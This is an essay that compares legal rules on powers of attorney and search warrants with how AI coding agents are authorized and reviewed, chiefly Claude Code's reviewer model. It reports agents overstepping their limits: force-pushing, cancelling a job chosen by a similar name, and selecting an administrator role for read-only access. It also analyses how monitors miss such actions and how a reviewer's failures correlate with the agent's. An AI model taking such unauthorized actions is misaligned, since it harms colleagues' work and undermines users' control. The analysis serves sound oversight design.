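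A general authorization is not enough for some serious acts. The Uniform Power of Attorney Act (2006), which most US states have adopted, covers documents that let one person (the agent) manage the property of another (the principal). Even if the principal grants authority to do everything the principal could do, the agent may not make gifts, change the beneficiary of a life insurance policy or delegate the authority unless the document expressly grants that power. The act's standard form lists these powers separately, with a warning that they could significantly reduce the principal's property, and the principal initials each one they want to grant. An express power to make gifts still normally has a yearly limit for each recipient.

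The Louisiana Civil Code similarly requires an agent to have express authority to sell, buy, mortgage or lease something, to borrow money, or to settle a dispute. But the principal doesn't have to describe the property or its location. A power to "sell land" can be enough, so authority can be express without being specific.

That is a reasonable rule for the principal's own land but a poor one for a shared server, where "you may delete remote branches" is express permission but could still lead an agent to delete a colleague's work. A sensible combination for AI agents would let them take minor steps, such as creating a temporary folder, without permission. They would need express permission before deleting, paying or publishing, and also a named target or a written standard whenever the target might belong to someone else.

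### "Cancel my job"

The agent told to "cancel my job" had express permission to cancel a job, but it chose which one by the closest name. Anthropic says its reviewer model would block the deletion because the user may not have meant that job and it could have belonged to someone else.

The request may have been specific enough. If the user had only one job running, "my job" identified it as precisely as a job number would have. Clusters generally record who submitted each job, so under the *Steele* test a reasonable effort to identify the job would start by listing the user's own. That record is much stronger evidence of ownership than a similar name, particularly on a team where several people run versions of the same experiment.

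Suppose the list shows two jobs, one the user started yesterday and one from this morning. The agent is in the position of the officers in *Garrison* once they noticed the second apartment. It should stop and ask, because a wrong guess could throw away a day of computing. If the list shows no jobs, the agent should report that and stop. It should not search other people's jobs for something similar, because the user's request does not authorize it to cancel anyone else's work.

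An agent can also get the missing detail by asking a question that names the job, such as "Do you mean the job you started at 9:10 this morning?" The user can answer in a second, and a yes covers only that job. "Should I go ahead?" is just as quick to answer, but it doesn't confirm which job the user means, because the user may assume that the agent has found the right one.

An agent's actions are also easier to check when the user names the target. The reviewer model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the cluster's replies. If the agent tries to cancel job "abc123", which the user never mentioned, the reviewer can't determine whether the ID came from the cluster or the agent made it up.

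### Rules that let almost anything run

Users can also give permission in advance. In Claude Code, a user tired of approving the same command can write a rule that allows it automatically. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written a rule allowing shell commands (text instructions to the operating system). Five percent had allowed every shell command, and another 43 percent had allowed any command that starts an interpreter, a program such as Python that runs code.

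A rule that allows Python names only one program, but the agent writes the code that Python runs, and that code can delete a folder, upload a file or start another program. Anthropic considers such rules essentially equivalent to allowing everything. They have the same flaw as the warrant that named John Entick but not which of his papers to take, because they specify the tool but not what the agent may do with it.

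Anthropic does not state what the two smaller percentages are shares of. If they are shares of all active users, which seems the natural reading, about 97% of the people who wrote a rule had allowed nearly anything. If they are shares of the people who wrote rules, the proportion is just under half. The practice was also spreading by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

Other shortcuts were even more common. Anthropic found that 62 percent of users had turned off permission prompts at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts off.

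People sometimes write broad rules for practical reasons rather than out of carelessness. Someone who wants an agent to test a program may need it to run Python dozens of times an hour, with different code each time, and nobody can write a separate rule for code that does not exist yet. Anthropic notes that many people set up these broad rules for convenience while approving other commands by hand. Switching to auto mode, which sends commands to the reviewer model, suspends those rules but keeps narrower ones, such as permission to run a code formatter.

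The formatter rule is a good standing permission for the same reason housing inspections were acceptable in *Camara*. Every use is much like the last, and a bad result is easy to undo. Permission to upload code is less suitable unless it names a destination. As Anthropic points out, an upload that is routine when it goes to the team's private repository can be a leak when it goes to a public one.

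### Consent to something else

A reviewer can recognize a dangerous action and still allow it because the user seems to have agreed. Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which Claude Code had tried to go too far, and its reviewer model let about nine through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer correctly identified the danger but misjudged whether the consent the user had given covered that particular action.

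For example, one user had told an agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of proposed changes that a programmer submits for review). The agent then tried to force-push, which replaces the history stored on the server and can erase a colleague's work. Cleaning up a pull request sometimes involves a force-push, so the request was relevant, but the user had not mentioned one. In another kind of miss, the reviewer treated a user's single approval of an earlier action as if it covered a similar new one.

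Nine misses are too few to show how common each kind of mistake is, but the pattern suggests that a reviewer with more information about dangerous commands would still make many of the same errors. Anthropic tried to fix the problem by rewriting the reviewer's instructions and found no change that did more good than harm.

Those instructions already treat anything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorized until the user says otherwise, so "clean up my branches" does not permit deleting a batch of them, and "can we fix this?" is a question rather than an order. The model evidently has trouble applying this rule when the conversation contains something that resembles consent. People probably do too. A manager who remembers agreeing to "sort out the invoices" may not remember whether that included paying them.

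A system can record approvals in a form that needs less interpretation. If a user approves a force-push, the record could list the action, the branch, and when the approval expires. A program can compare the next command with that record, and an approval for one branch will not match a command for another. The agent could still cite the user's original message as its reason for acting, but the message would no longer have to serve as the permission.

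### Credentials that enforce the limits

Permission in words depends on the agent to respect it. A delegated credential, which gives an agent part of its principal's access, lets the server enforce the limits instead. It can restrict what the agent does in four main ways:

- **Tool:** The agent can read the list of jobs and cancel one, but can't change who has access to the cluster.
- **Target:** The credential works for one job, one repository or one folder.
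- **Amount:** The agent can spend up to a fixed sum or delete up to a fixed number of files.
- **Time:** The credential stops working after an hour, or after one use.

Older access tokens often covered only a broad category, such as "payments". Rich Authorization Requests, an internet standard from 2023, lets a program request much narrower permission. One of its examples is a single payment of 123.50 euros to a named merchant. If an agent with that permission tried to pay someone else, the bank could refuse without working out what the customer had meant.

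Someone still has to choose the right credential, and the agent should not do it alone. Anthropic reports that when someone at the company asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the account. The request was specific, but the role would have allowed far more than the user wanted, a mismatch that auto mode caught.

Permission can also grow when an agent, such as a coding agent, starts a second agent, called a subagent, and gives it part of the task. The subagent receives its instructions as though they came from the user, so, as Anthropic explains, they all look authorized. Anthropic therefore has the reviewer check the task when the first agent delegates it, while the reviewer can still see whether the user asked for it. The Uniform Power of Attorney Act addresses the same risk by requiring express permission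 to delegate.

In 2014, Google researchers and colleagues described a credential called a macaroon, whose holder can add restrictions but not remove any. An agent whose macaroon lets it delete 12 branches could use it to give a subagent permission to delete three of them, but not any branch outside the 12.

These limits work only for things a server can check, such as whether a branch is on a list or has been merged. A server can't check whether anybody still needs the branch. A credential also permits an action whether the user has ordered it or only suggested it. For example, an email user who plans to let an agent archive some messages later may give it permission from the start, and the agent can then archive them too early.

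Narrow credentials also take work to maintain. Anthropic describes a similar problem with sandboxes, which confine an agent to an isolated part of the computer. Sandboxes are safe, but someone has to configure each new capability, and anything that needs network access breaks the isolation. An engineer who gets tired of adding permissions one by one may decide to grant them all.

### Approving a purpose, a plan or a command

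A user who wants to stay in control of an agent can approve its work at roughly three levels of detail.

| What the user approves | Example | What the agent still decides | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A purpose | "Keep the repository tidy" | Which branches to delete, when and how | The agent's idea of tidy differs from the user's |
| A plan | "Save a list of these 12 merged branches, then delete them" | The exact commands | Something changes after the user approves |
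| A command | The instruction that deletes one branch | Which command to propose next | The user can't tell what the command will do |

Approving every command gives the user the most control in theory, but it takes a lot of effort. Suppose tidying a repository takes 40 commands and gains the user 3 units of benefit. If the effort of each approval reduces that benefit by 0.1, approving every command reduces it by 4, and the user would be better off without the agent. Reading a plan instead might reduce the benefit by 0.5. If three unexpected steps then need separate approval, the total reduction is 0.8, which leaves a benefit of 2.2.

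A command can also be exact but unclear. The developer who lost 48,218 files could have read a command to clear a test folder and seen nothing wrong, because it did not show that some of the folders inside pointed to real files. A plan is often easier to judge because it explains how the steps fit together, and Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than single commands. This suggests that they don't approve plans automatically, though it doesn't prove that they read plans more carefully, since the plans may be worse.

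Courts don't expect a warrant to describe every step either. In *Dalia v. United States*, the FBI had a court order to hide a microphone in a man's office. The order did not mention breaking in, but agents secretly entered at night to install the microphone. The Supreme Court upheld the entry in 1979, holding that officers can usually decide how to carry out a warrant, though a court may later review whether they did so reasonably.

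Agents need similar freedom, because even a good plan will miss something. A program may need a newer version of a library, or a test may fail for an unexpected reason. An agent that stops for every such surprise isn't much use. Without asking, an agent can usually install a library that the project already lists, because that is incidental to the task and easy to reverse.

Leaving the method open is riskier when the method itself does harm. A user who approves an update to a website has not approved skipping the safety check that would have stopped it, just as the person who asked for billing access had not approved an administrator's role. A plan should therefore name any step that overrides a safeguard, expands the agent's access or changes something outside the project, even if the step seems like a technical detail.

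The plan can also allow for some surprises. A plan to delete the 12 branches could include an instruction to keep any that have changed since the user saw the list. If a colleague then adds a fix to one of them, the agent deletes the other 11 and reports the one it kept.

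## What makes a review independent

A user who approves the deletion of 12 named branches has settled what the agent may delete, but someone still has to judge the evidence that nobody needs those branches. If only the agent judges it, a bad inference can go unnoticed even when the list of names is exact. US courts want someone other than the police to judge the evidence for a search, even when the police have a strong case.

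In *Johnson v. United States* (1948), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a search of a Seattle hotel room. An informer had told a detective that people were smoking opium in the hotel. The detective went there with four federal narcotics agents, who all recognized the smell and followed it to Room 1. They didn't know who was inside. A woman opened the door and denied that there was any smell. The detective arrested her, and the officers found opium and smoking equipment that was still warm.

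The officers were right, and the Court thought their evidence might have persuaded a magistrate to issue a warrant. It held the search unlawful anyway, because they had never applied for one. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that police may rely on the usual inferences from evidence, but that those inferences must be drawn by "a neutral and detached magistrate" rather than by an officer "engaged in the often competitive enterprise of ferreting out crime".

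The search was rejected because the officers judged the evidence themselves, even though it was good. Officers who are about to search a room generally think their evidence is good enough, so if good evidence excused them from asking a magistrate, they would in effect decide for themselves when to ask. The government's only reasons for skipping the warrant were inconvenience and a slight delay.

An agent about to delete a branch is in much the same position as the detective, because it has gathered the evidence and already has a plan that depends on it. A review is independent when the reviewer does not share the actor's stake in the plan, judges the evidence afresh and can refuse to approve the action.

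### No stake in the answer

In *Coolidge v. New Hampshire* (1971), the Supreme Court held that a warrant to search a murder suspect's car was invalid because the state's attorney general had signed it. State law allowed him to sign warrants, but he was in charge of the investigation and later led the prosecution. The state argued that any magistrate would have signed the warrant. The Court did not ask whether the attorney general had actually been biased, because it thought prosecutors and police could not be neutral about their own investigations.

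A much smaller stake was enough to compromise a reviewer's independence in *Connally v. Georgia* (1977). Georgia's justices of the peace earned $5 for each search warrant they issued and nothing for refusing one. The justice who issued the warrant had no salary and had issued about 10,000 search and arrest warrants since January 1973. He admitted that he would be a liar if he said the fee never entered his mind. Georgia's highest court had considered $5 too little to matter, but the U.S. Supreme Court disagreed because the fee gave him a financial incentive to approve warrants.

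A reviewer model earns no fees, but its developers can create the same imbalance if they adjust it only when users complain about blocked actions. A company that sells both the agent and the reviewer has a commercial reason to let this happen.

### Enough competence for the decision

A neutral reviewer also has to understand the request. In *Shadwick v. City of Tampa* (1972), a man arrested for impaired driving challenged a warrant issued by a court clerk, whose job required no legal training. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld the clerk's authority to issue such warrants, holding that a magistrate must be neutral, detached, and able to recognize probable cause.

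The clerks met the test partly because their power was limited. They could issue arrest warrants for breaches of city ordinances, such as drunkenness or trespass, but not search warrants or arrest warrants for breaches of state law. The Court added that a judge with a crowded docket might give an application less attention than a clerk would.

Companies could limit reviewer models in the same way. A small, cheap model can probably check whether a branch is on an approved list, but it may be unable to predict whether a change to a live database will corrupt customer records. A company could let it approve branch deletions and send database changes to a stronger model or an engineer.

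### Distance from the work

A reviewer can also lose its independence by taking part in the action it reviews. In *Lo-Ji Sales, Inc. v. New York* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a town justice who had watched two films from an adult bookstore before signing a warrant to search it. The warrant listed those two films and left room to add anything else he found obscene during the search. He then went to the store with ten police officers and prosecutors.

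Over nearly six hours, he sampled 23 films for two or three minutes each and looked through magazines for between ten seconds and a minute. He also told the officers to take "similar" items, which left them to decide what was similar. The party left with 397 magazines and 431 reels of film, among other things. That night the police added a list of the seized items to the warrant, which grew from 2 pages to 16.

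The Court did not question the town justice's sincerity, but it said he had become "a member, if not the leader, of the search party". It also said that magistrates don't lose their neutrality just by leaving the office to be available to the police. A reviewer model can therefore check commands one by one while the agent works and still be independent. If it also wrote the commands, it would be approving its own plan, which would put it in the town justice's position.

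### Information the applicant does not control

A magistrate usually learns the facts from the officer who wants the warrant, so even an ideal magistrate can make a bad decision if the officer's account is false. The oath gives the officer a reason to tell the truth, but it doesn't let the magistrate check the account.

*Franks v. Delaware* (1978) concerned a sworn police statement used to obtain a warrant. According to PastPaperHero's *Franks v. Delaware, 438 U.S. 154 (1978)*, the statement attributed descriptions of Franks's clothing to his employers. Franks said the statement contained falsehoods and asked to call witnesses. The Delaware courts refused, under a rule that a defendant could never challenge such a statement after a magistrate had issued the warrant.

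The U.S. Supreme Court reversed. It held that defendants must get a hearing if they make a substantial preliminary showing that the officer included a false statement knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth. The statement must also have been necessary to the finding of probable cause.

This rule would miss most false statements by agents. An agent that wrongly reports a branch as abandoned has usually made an honest mistake, and the branch's owner loses just as much as if the agent had lied. A reviewer therefore needs some way to check whether the report is true before the branch is deleted.

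### Hearing only one side

Franks could complain only after the search, because a magistrate normally hears only from the police before issuing a warrant. The police can hardly invite a suspect to object, since the suspect might hide the evidence. But if the police leave out an innocent explanation, perhaps because they never thought of it, nobody else is there to mention it.

In the bookstore case, the state argued that the justice's presence during the search had given the store an immediate hearing. The Court rejected this argument. Such a hearing probably could not have worked, since the only store employee present was already under arrest.

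A company usually has less reason to exclude the other side from an agent's review. An agent that plans to delete a colleague's branch can warn the colleague and wait a day, since the worst the colleague can do in response is save the work. If the colleague doesn't answer, a second model could search for evidence that the branch is still in use, such as a recent mention in the team's messages. The second model should do its own search, because arguing over the agent's summary would not uncover anything the agent had missed.

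### How Claude Code's reviewer works

Anthropic's reviewer model for Claude Code does not take the agent's word for anything, because it never receives the agent's account at all. Commands that only read or search files run without review. So do edits inside the project folder, which programmers can inspect and undo using version control. Most other actions go through the following steps:

1. A fast filter answers yes or no to blocking the action, without writing out any reasoning. Its instructions tell it to lean toward blocking.
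2. If the filter allows the action, it runs. If not, the model examines the same material again, this time reasoning in writing, and makes the final decision.
3. If the slower check also blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent stops and a person takes over.

In both checks, the model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations and the results of its commands.

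An agent's explanations are a problem for a reviewer because an agent that has misread a request will often have a plausible argument for its reading, and that argument may be what misled it. The reviewer got worse at catching overreaching actions when Anthropic also showed it the agent's messages and the command results. Anthropic suspects that a shorter record is easier to read and gives the agent's framing less influence. Similarly, the monitoring system that reviewed the Mythos 5 incident flagged far more once researchers removed the model's reasoning.

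Anthropic also tried removing the user's messages. That version missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly requested.

This design hides good reasons from the reviewer along with bad ones. Suppose an agent tries to delete 12 branches after confirming with the server that all of them are merged. The reviewer never sees the server's answer, so it can't distinguish this deletion from a careless one. Anthropic accepts this limitation partly because command results can contain instructions planted by an attacker. Still, without that evidence the reviewer can't confirm that the deletion is justified, just as a magistrate can't find probable cause without hearing from the police.

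The reviewer mainly checks authorization. It can compare a command with the user's request, but it has little basis for judging whether a branch is stale.

### What the reviewer gets wrong

Anthropic tested the fast filter alone and then the two checks together:

| | Fast filter alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 real ones | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overreaching actions missed, out of 52 real ones | 6.6% | 17% |
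| Data leaks missed, out of 1,000 invented ones | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower check can only release actions that the fast filter has blocked, so it makes the reviewer miss more overreaching ones. It released about 810 of the 850 harmless actions that the filter had blocked, along with five or six of the 52 overreaching ones.

Whether the slower check is worth adding depends on how often the agent goes too far. If it does so in one of every 1,000 actions that reach the reviewer, then over 10,000 actions the slower check spares users about 810 needless blocks and lets through about one more harmful action. This is worthwhile if a harmful action is less than about 780 times as bad as a needless block. With the earlier figures of 50 for a lost branch and 0.1 for an interruption, the harmful action is 500 times as bad, so the slower check is worth adding. But if one action in 100 goes too far,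 the cutoff falls to about 77, and the fast filter would do better alone.

The 17 percent figure comes from nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. The cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so they leave out any overreach that nobody noticed.

Anthropic says the reviewer is a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise turn off all permission prompts, but arguably a step backward for someone who carefully checks every action. It also says the reviewer should not replace careful human review of high-stakes systems.

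### Two checks that fail together

A company could add a second reviewer that can block actions the first one allowed. Suppose each reviewer misses 10 percent of bad actions. Only 1 percent (0.1 × 0.1) will get past both if their mistakes are independent, but 10 percent still will if they miss exactly the same actions.

Most pairs probably fall somewhere in between, because some cases are hard for everyone. Suppose 80 percent of bad actions are easy to spot and each reviewer misses 2 percent of them, while the other 20 percent are hard and each reviewer misses 42 percent. Each still misses 10 percent overall. But even if neither reviewer influences the other, together they miss

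0.8 × 0.02² + 0.2 × 0.42² = 0.036,

or 3.6 percent, over three times what independence would predict.

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies this reasoning to an AI model that writes software and another that checks it. Let b be the chance that the builder makes a mistake in a given situation, and t the chance that the checker misses it. Across all situations, the share in which a mistake gets past both is

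average of b × average of t + covariance of b and t.

The covariance is positive when the situations that confuse the builder also tend to confuse the checker. It is zero if what confuses one is unrelated to what confuses the other, and it can be negative if the checker is strongest where the builder is weakest.

Ghanem proposes measuring a checker's independence with a coincident-failure ratio. An engineer plants mistakes that the builder did not make and records what share the checker misses, then does the same with the builder's own mistakes. If the checker misses 10 percent of the first set and 30 percent of the second, the ratio is 3. A ratio of 1 means that the checker catches the builder's mistakes as often as it catches others. The engineer should measure the ratio separately for each type of mistake, and again whenever either model changes.

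Ghanem describes several experiments by others but ran no new one. In one, five coding agents using 23 models wrote 48 programs to the same specification. Many failed on the same inputs, particularly where the specification was hard or ambiguous. Variety still helped, since a majority vote among three programs reduced the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. In another experiment, with 12 models, a vote among five programs achieved less than half of the improvement that independent failures would have given. A third study found that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable.

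The result about ambiguous specifications is worrying for requests like "clean up old branches". If the agent takes this to include remote branches, a similar reviewer may do the same. Such a reviewer could meet every requirement in the court cases and still miss the same problems the agent misses. Using a reviewer from another company may not help much, since companies often train their models on the same public data.

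Claude Code's reviewer belongs to the same family of models as the agent, so it matters whether it misses the agent's own mistakes more often than planted ones. It missed 17 percent of the real overreaching actions and 5.7 percent of the invented leaks. This ratio of 3 isn't a fair comparison, because these are different kinds of mistake and a leak is often recognizable without knowing much about what the user wanted. A fair test would compare how often the reviewer misses the agent's own unauthorized deletions with how often it misses similar ones planted by people.

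An ordinary program that checks whether a branch is merged doesn't share a language model's tendencies. Ghanem prefers such tools wherever they exist, but thinks their weakness is that they cover little. The merge check cannot determine what the user meant, but it can supply the kind of fact that Anthropic's reviewer lacks.

### Signed facts from other sources

A reviewer can get facts without relying on the agent's account of them. *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, from June 2026, proposes using attestations, which are signed statements from separate services that each check one fact. The agent acts as a courier:

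1. It declares the action it proposes and receives a unique number for it, along with a list of facts that it must establish.
2. It asks a separate service to check each fact. The service signs its answer together with the number and an expiry time.
3. It takes the signed answers to a gatekeeper program, which checks the signatures, numbers and expiry times.
4. The gatekeeper applies a fixed rule. If every condition holds, it carries out the action or gives the agent a narrow permission to do so. Otherwise it refuses.

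The agent can't write the answers itself, because it doesn't have the services' signing keys. It also can't reuse an answer from an earlier action, because the number won't match.

In the paper's main example, an agent asks to release new software to customers. One service reports on the automatic tests, another on the code review and a third on a security scan. The rule requires that the tests passed and covered at least 80 percent of the code, that at least two people approved the code with no comments left unresolved, and that the scan found no serious vulnerabilities. Even if the agent has an excellent argument for releasing the software with one approval, the argument can't change the result.

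For old branches, the server could sign a statement showing that a branch is merged and when it last changed. This would restore the evidence Claude Code's reviewer lacks, without the agent's commentary.

The design has a prototype but no published error rates. Collecting several signatures would be too slow for routine commands, and the design does not check whether the declared action is what the principal wanted.

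### A justification with fixed fields

*Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure*, from May 2026, gives the name Justification Proof to the record it requires before an agent may change anything. Here are its five fields, filled in for an agent that proposes to shut down a cloud server:

| Field | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Change | The proposed action and its target | Shut down this one server |
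| Context | The relevant facts at the time | Its traffic, its owner and the systems that depend on it |
| Policy | The rules that apply, including their versions | The rules for destructive actions |
| Risk | How serious the action is and how much approval it needs | Critical if another system depends on the server |
| Boundary | The most that the agent may do | Shut down only this server, within five minutes, if it has no active traffic |

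The agent proposes the change, but other software gathers the facts and fills in the record. This replaces a claim such as "the instance appears unused" with details that someone can check.

Several evaluators then judge the same record. The prototype has seven. Together they check the rules, the system's state, the risk and the predicted effects, and they can bring in a person. A high-risk action needs four approvals from at least three of the five types of evaluator. For protected systems, the person and the evaluators that check dependencies can each veto the action. Once an action is approved, the agent gets a temporary credential that covers only what the boundary allows.

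In the paper's test, the prototype handled 10,000 simulated requests, 2,400 of them unsafe. It blocked every unsafe request or referred it for further review. A simpler system that only checked the rules let 336 through, because its information was out of date or incomplete. The average decision took 58 milliseconds.

The perfect score mostly shows that the software enforced its own rules on problems its designers had anticipated. A system that refused everything would have scored just as well on the unsafe requests, and the results don't include the share of the 7,600 acceptable requests that the system wrongly stopped. In a separate, more informative test, 61 of 200 cases in which an evaluator produced a malformed answer would have gone ahead if one evaluator's approval had been enough.

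### A complete record with a false fact in it

A record with every field filled in and every signature valid can still be wrong, because a signature proves only which service made a statement, and that service may have been mistaken. Both papers acknowledge this.

Adding evaluators doesn't help catch errors that come from a source they all rely on. Suppose four evaluators each miss 10 percent of bad actions independently, so that all four miss only 0.01 percent. Now suppose they all use the same table to look up who owns a server, and for 2 percent of bad actions the table wrongly names the user as the owner. If none of them has another way to notice the error, all four will miss at least that 2 percent. *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* gives the same warning about evaluators that share a data source or a blind spot.

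A fact can also be true when the service signs it but false by the time the agent acts. For example, a colleague might add a fix to a merged branch a minute after the server checks it. An expiry time limits this gap but doesn't eliminate it, so the gatekeeper should check the branch again just before deleting it. The Justification Proof for the cloud server similarly requires another check for active traffic just before the shutdown.

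Sometimes all the facts supplied are true but the important one is missing. The developer who lost 48,218 files had a real test folder, and the agent had permission to clear it. A service could have signed both facts without revealing the pointers inside the folder. The people who write the rule have to think to ask about pointers, and they may not until after an accident.

These are good reasons not to treat a complete record as proof, but it is still stronger evidence than the agent's own account. An engineer can test the merge check on branches whose history is known, and correcting it once improves every later decision that uses it. An agent's argument may be different each time, so correcting one does little to improve the next.

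The people affected also need a way to dispute the facts, as Franks did. Because the gatekeeper's rule is fixed and the log keeps the evidence, an engineer can apply the rule again without the disputed fact. Suppose a colleague says a deleted branch was never merged. If the rule would have refused the deletion without the claim that the branch was merged, the engineer should restore the branch and stop relying on the merge check until someone finds the fault.

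## When approval becomes a rubber stamp

A reviewer can be neutral, competent and free to refuse, and still approve requests without reading them. Approval is a rubber stamp when the decision barely depends on the content of the request. This can be worse than having no reviewer if other people become less careful because they think somebody has checked.

### Why the approval rate is weak evidence

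A high approval rate does not by itself show that a reviewer is rubber-stamping, though critics usually cite it as evidence. If an agent makes 1,000 requests and 20 are bad, a perfect reviewer refuses those 20 and approves the other 980, or 98 percent. A reviewer who refuses 20 requests at random, without reading any, also approves 98 percent, but will probably stop at most one bad request.

Telling these reviewers apart takes other evidence. One clue is time. Nobody can read five pages in 20 seconds, although a reviewer who takes an hour may have spent it on something else. Another clue is whether the reviewer rejects weaker requests more often. The most direct test is to plant a request known to be bad and see whether the reviewer refuses it.

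### Three minutes for a search warrant

The best evidence on how judges review warrants comes from Utah, where police officers apply online and the software records when a judge opens an application and when the judge decides. *Unwarranted Warrants* (De Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) covers 33,465 applications that more than 3,200 officers sent to nearly 120 judges between March 2017 and January 2020.

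The judges approved over 93 percent of applications on first submission and over 98 percent eventually. The figures are about 90 and 97 percent if applications that officers withdrew count as failures. The median review took three minutes and three seconds, and one in ten took less than a minute.

The median affidavit (the officer's sworn statement) was 979 words long, which would take an average adult about four minutes to read at the typical nonfiction speed of about 238 words a minute. Judges probably read legal documents faster than that, but the researchers still concluded that judges had skimmed or not fully read at least half of the applications they approved.

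Several judges objected that many applications don't need a full reading, so the researchers tried leaving out the easy ones. Without drunk-driving applications, which mostly use standard wording, the median approval took 3:11 instead of 2:50. Leaving out resubmissions added three seconds, and leaving out applications that closely resembled others made the median slightly shorter.

The judges' best defense is that a typical approval leaves time to read the facts of the case, the part of an affidavit that matters most. The facts take up only about half of an affidavit, and the rest is standard wording, a list of items and an account of the officer's experience. The median statement of facts has 465 words, which an average reader could finish in about two minutes. But many approvals were too fast for the judge to have read even the facts. One judge took 46 seconds to approve a night-time, no-knock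 search on an application with nearly 2,700 words of dense factual argument.

The length of an application also had almost no correlation with the time a judge spent on it (0.069, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Once the researchers accounted for differences such as the type of crime and the judge's background, every 600 extra words added about a minute. This suggests judges do spend more time on longer applications, but go through the extra text at about two and a half times the average reading speed.

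The researchers also read 231 random approved warrants. Most seemed justified, but several had thin evidence or covered too much. In one case, officers who had found a stolen gun under a car seat got permission to take DNA from two people without explaining what the DNA would show. The researchers then read 40 of the warrants that judges had approved within a minute. One of these, approved in 39 seconds, allowed an officer to seize "a rose gold iPhone with a clear case and broken screen protector". It named no owner or address, so its wording covered anyone's phone that fit the description. The mistake was probably harmless, but a judge who read the warrant should have noticed it.

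### Signs that the judges were reading

De Figueiredo and colleagues do not think the Utah judges were simply rubber-stamping. The judges refused about 6 percent of first submissions, and officers often revised and resubmitted refused applications, in one case submitting the same application 17 times. Refusals also took a median of 6 minutes 54 seconds, more than twice as long as approvals, which suggests that judges slowed down when something looked wrong.

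Some of that extra time may have gone into typing, however, because judges have to give a reason when they refuse an application, whereas the software fills in most of the warrant when they approve one.

The researchers also point out that some judges approved nearly every application while others approved fewer than 80 percent, which wouldn't happen if they all approved everything. This seems weaker evidence to me, because it shows that the result depends on the judge when it should depend on the application. Police officers told the researchers that they sometimes held an application until a more favorable judge was on duty.

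The study has no measure of how many applications deserved approval, and the researchers did not have the texts of refused applications for comparison. Its review times are also upper limits, because the clock kept running if a judge opened an application and then took a phone call. Maximo Langer, who reviewed the study for the legal scholarship site Jotwell in December 2025, acknowledged the missing baseline but still found the results concerning. The researchers conclude that judges probably catch the worst applications and miss subtler problems, which seems about right.

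### Whether police screen their own requests

Judges were just as quick before applications went online. *Search Warrant Process* (Vanduizend, Sutton and Carter, 1985) reports a study of warrants in seven American cities. Researchers watched judges decide 84 applications, and the median decision took two minutes and 12 seconds. The cities were not a representative sample, but they gave a broad picture of how the process worked.

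The same study also contains some of the best evidence in the judges' favor. On average, police seized something in 91 percent of searches under a warrant. In *More on Search Warrants, Good Faith, and Probable Cause* (1986), Dripps argued that this success came from the work of applying. An officer has to investigate, write the application and get it past a judge, so an officer with weak evidence will usually try something easier, such as asking the suspect for permission to search. If so, most applications are good by the time a judge sees them, and even a careful judge would approve most of them.

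Dripps's opponent, a law professor named Duke, thought the police had inflated the seizure figures. He had some reason to think so, because police did not always file a report when they found nothing, and one detective described seizing something trivial, such as proof of identity, so that an informant would still look reliable. Dripps replied that he had already adjusted for missing reports and that officers in the study generally agreed that few searches came up empty.

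His argument doesn't apply well to AI agents, because asking takes them almost no effort. An officer with a weak case may decide that the paperwork isn't worth doing, but an agent can send its user 50 requests in an afternoon. Making applications easier may already have increased their number in Utah, where the daily average rose from about 27 in 2017 to 37 in 2019. The researchers suspect that the online system was one reason, along with the growing amount of digital evidence that police can ask for.

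Users may still have good reason to approve nearly everything an agent requests, because most of its commands are harmless. But they can't assume that the agent has already dropped its poorly justified requests.

### The court that approves 99 percent

The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court decides in secret whether the government may carry out certain kinds of surveillance, such as tapping the phone of a suspected spy. It approves over 99 percent of applications, and critics have long called it a rubber stamp.

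Lawfare, a national security site, reported that the FISA court's presiding judge, Reggie Walton, answered in 2013 by telling Congress that the court had required substantive changes to 24.4 percent of applications over three months. More recently, another judge on the court, James Boasberg, put the share at about 20 percent, according to Law360's *US judge says FISA court not rubber stamp for US intelligence agencies*. The court might ask, for example, how the government knows that the target, and not his wife, will be using a computer.

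The essay *Is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court Really a Rubber Stamp* explains why so many applications are changed but so few are refused. The government first submits a draft. A staff attorney tells the government the court's preliminary view, and the government can then add information before it files the final application. The approval rate counts only final applications, so it leaves out most of the disagreement.

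The same arrangement worries critics. Texas Public Radio (2013) noted that court staff may meet the government's lawyers two or three times a week, which could look as if they were working too closely together. A reviewer who helps improve an application may also feel some responsibility for it, a little like the town justice who joined the bookstore search.

Ordinary courts look no stricter. According to Lawfare, they refused only five of 13,593 wiretap applications between 2008 and 2012, an approval rate of 99.96 percent. Nobody seems to know how many of those applications judges changed before approving them.

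The changes are good evidence that somebody at the intelligence court reads the applications, but not that the court would notice a false statement. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found at least 17 significant errors or omissions in the four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. The court had approved all of them. A careful reader could have missed the problems, because the missing facts were in the FBI's files.

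### A dangerous command planted among routine ones

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of its permission prompts but reject 39 percent of the plans it proposes. The high approval rate alone doesn't show that users aren't reading the prompts, since most of the commands are probably safe. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with a planted error.

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers who knew only that they were joining a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused. Anthropic's reviewer model blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent).

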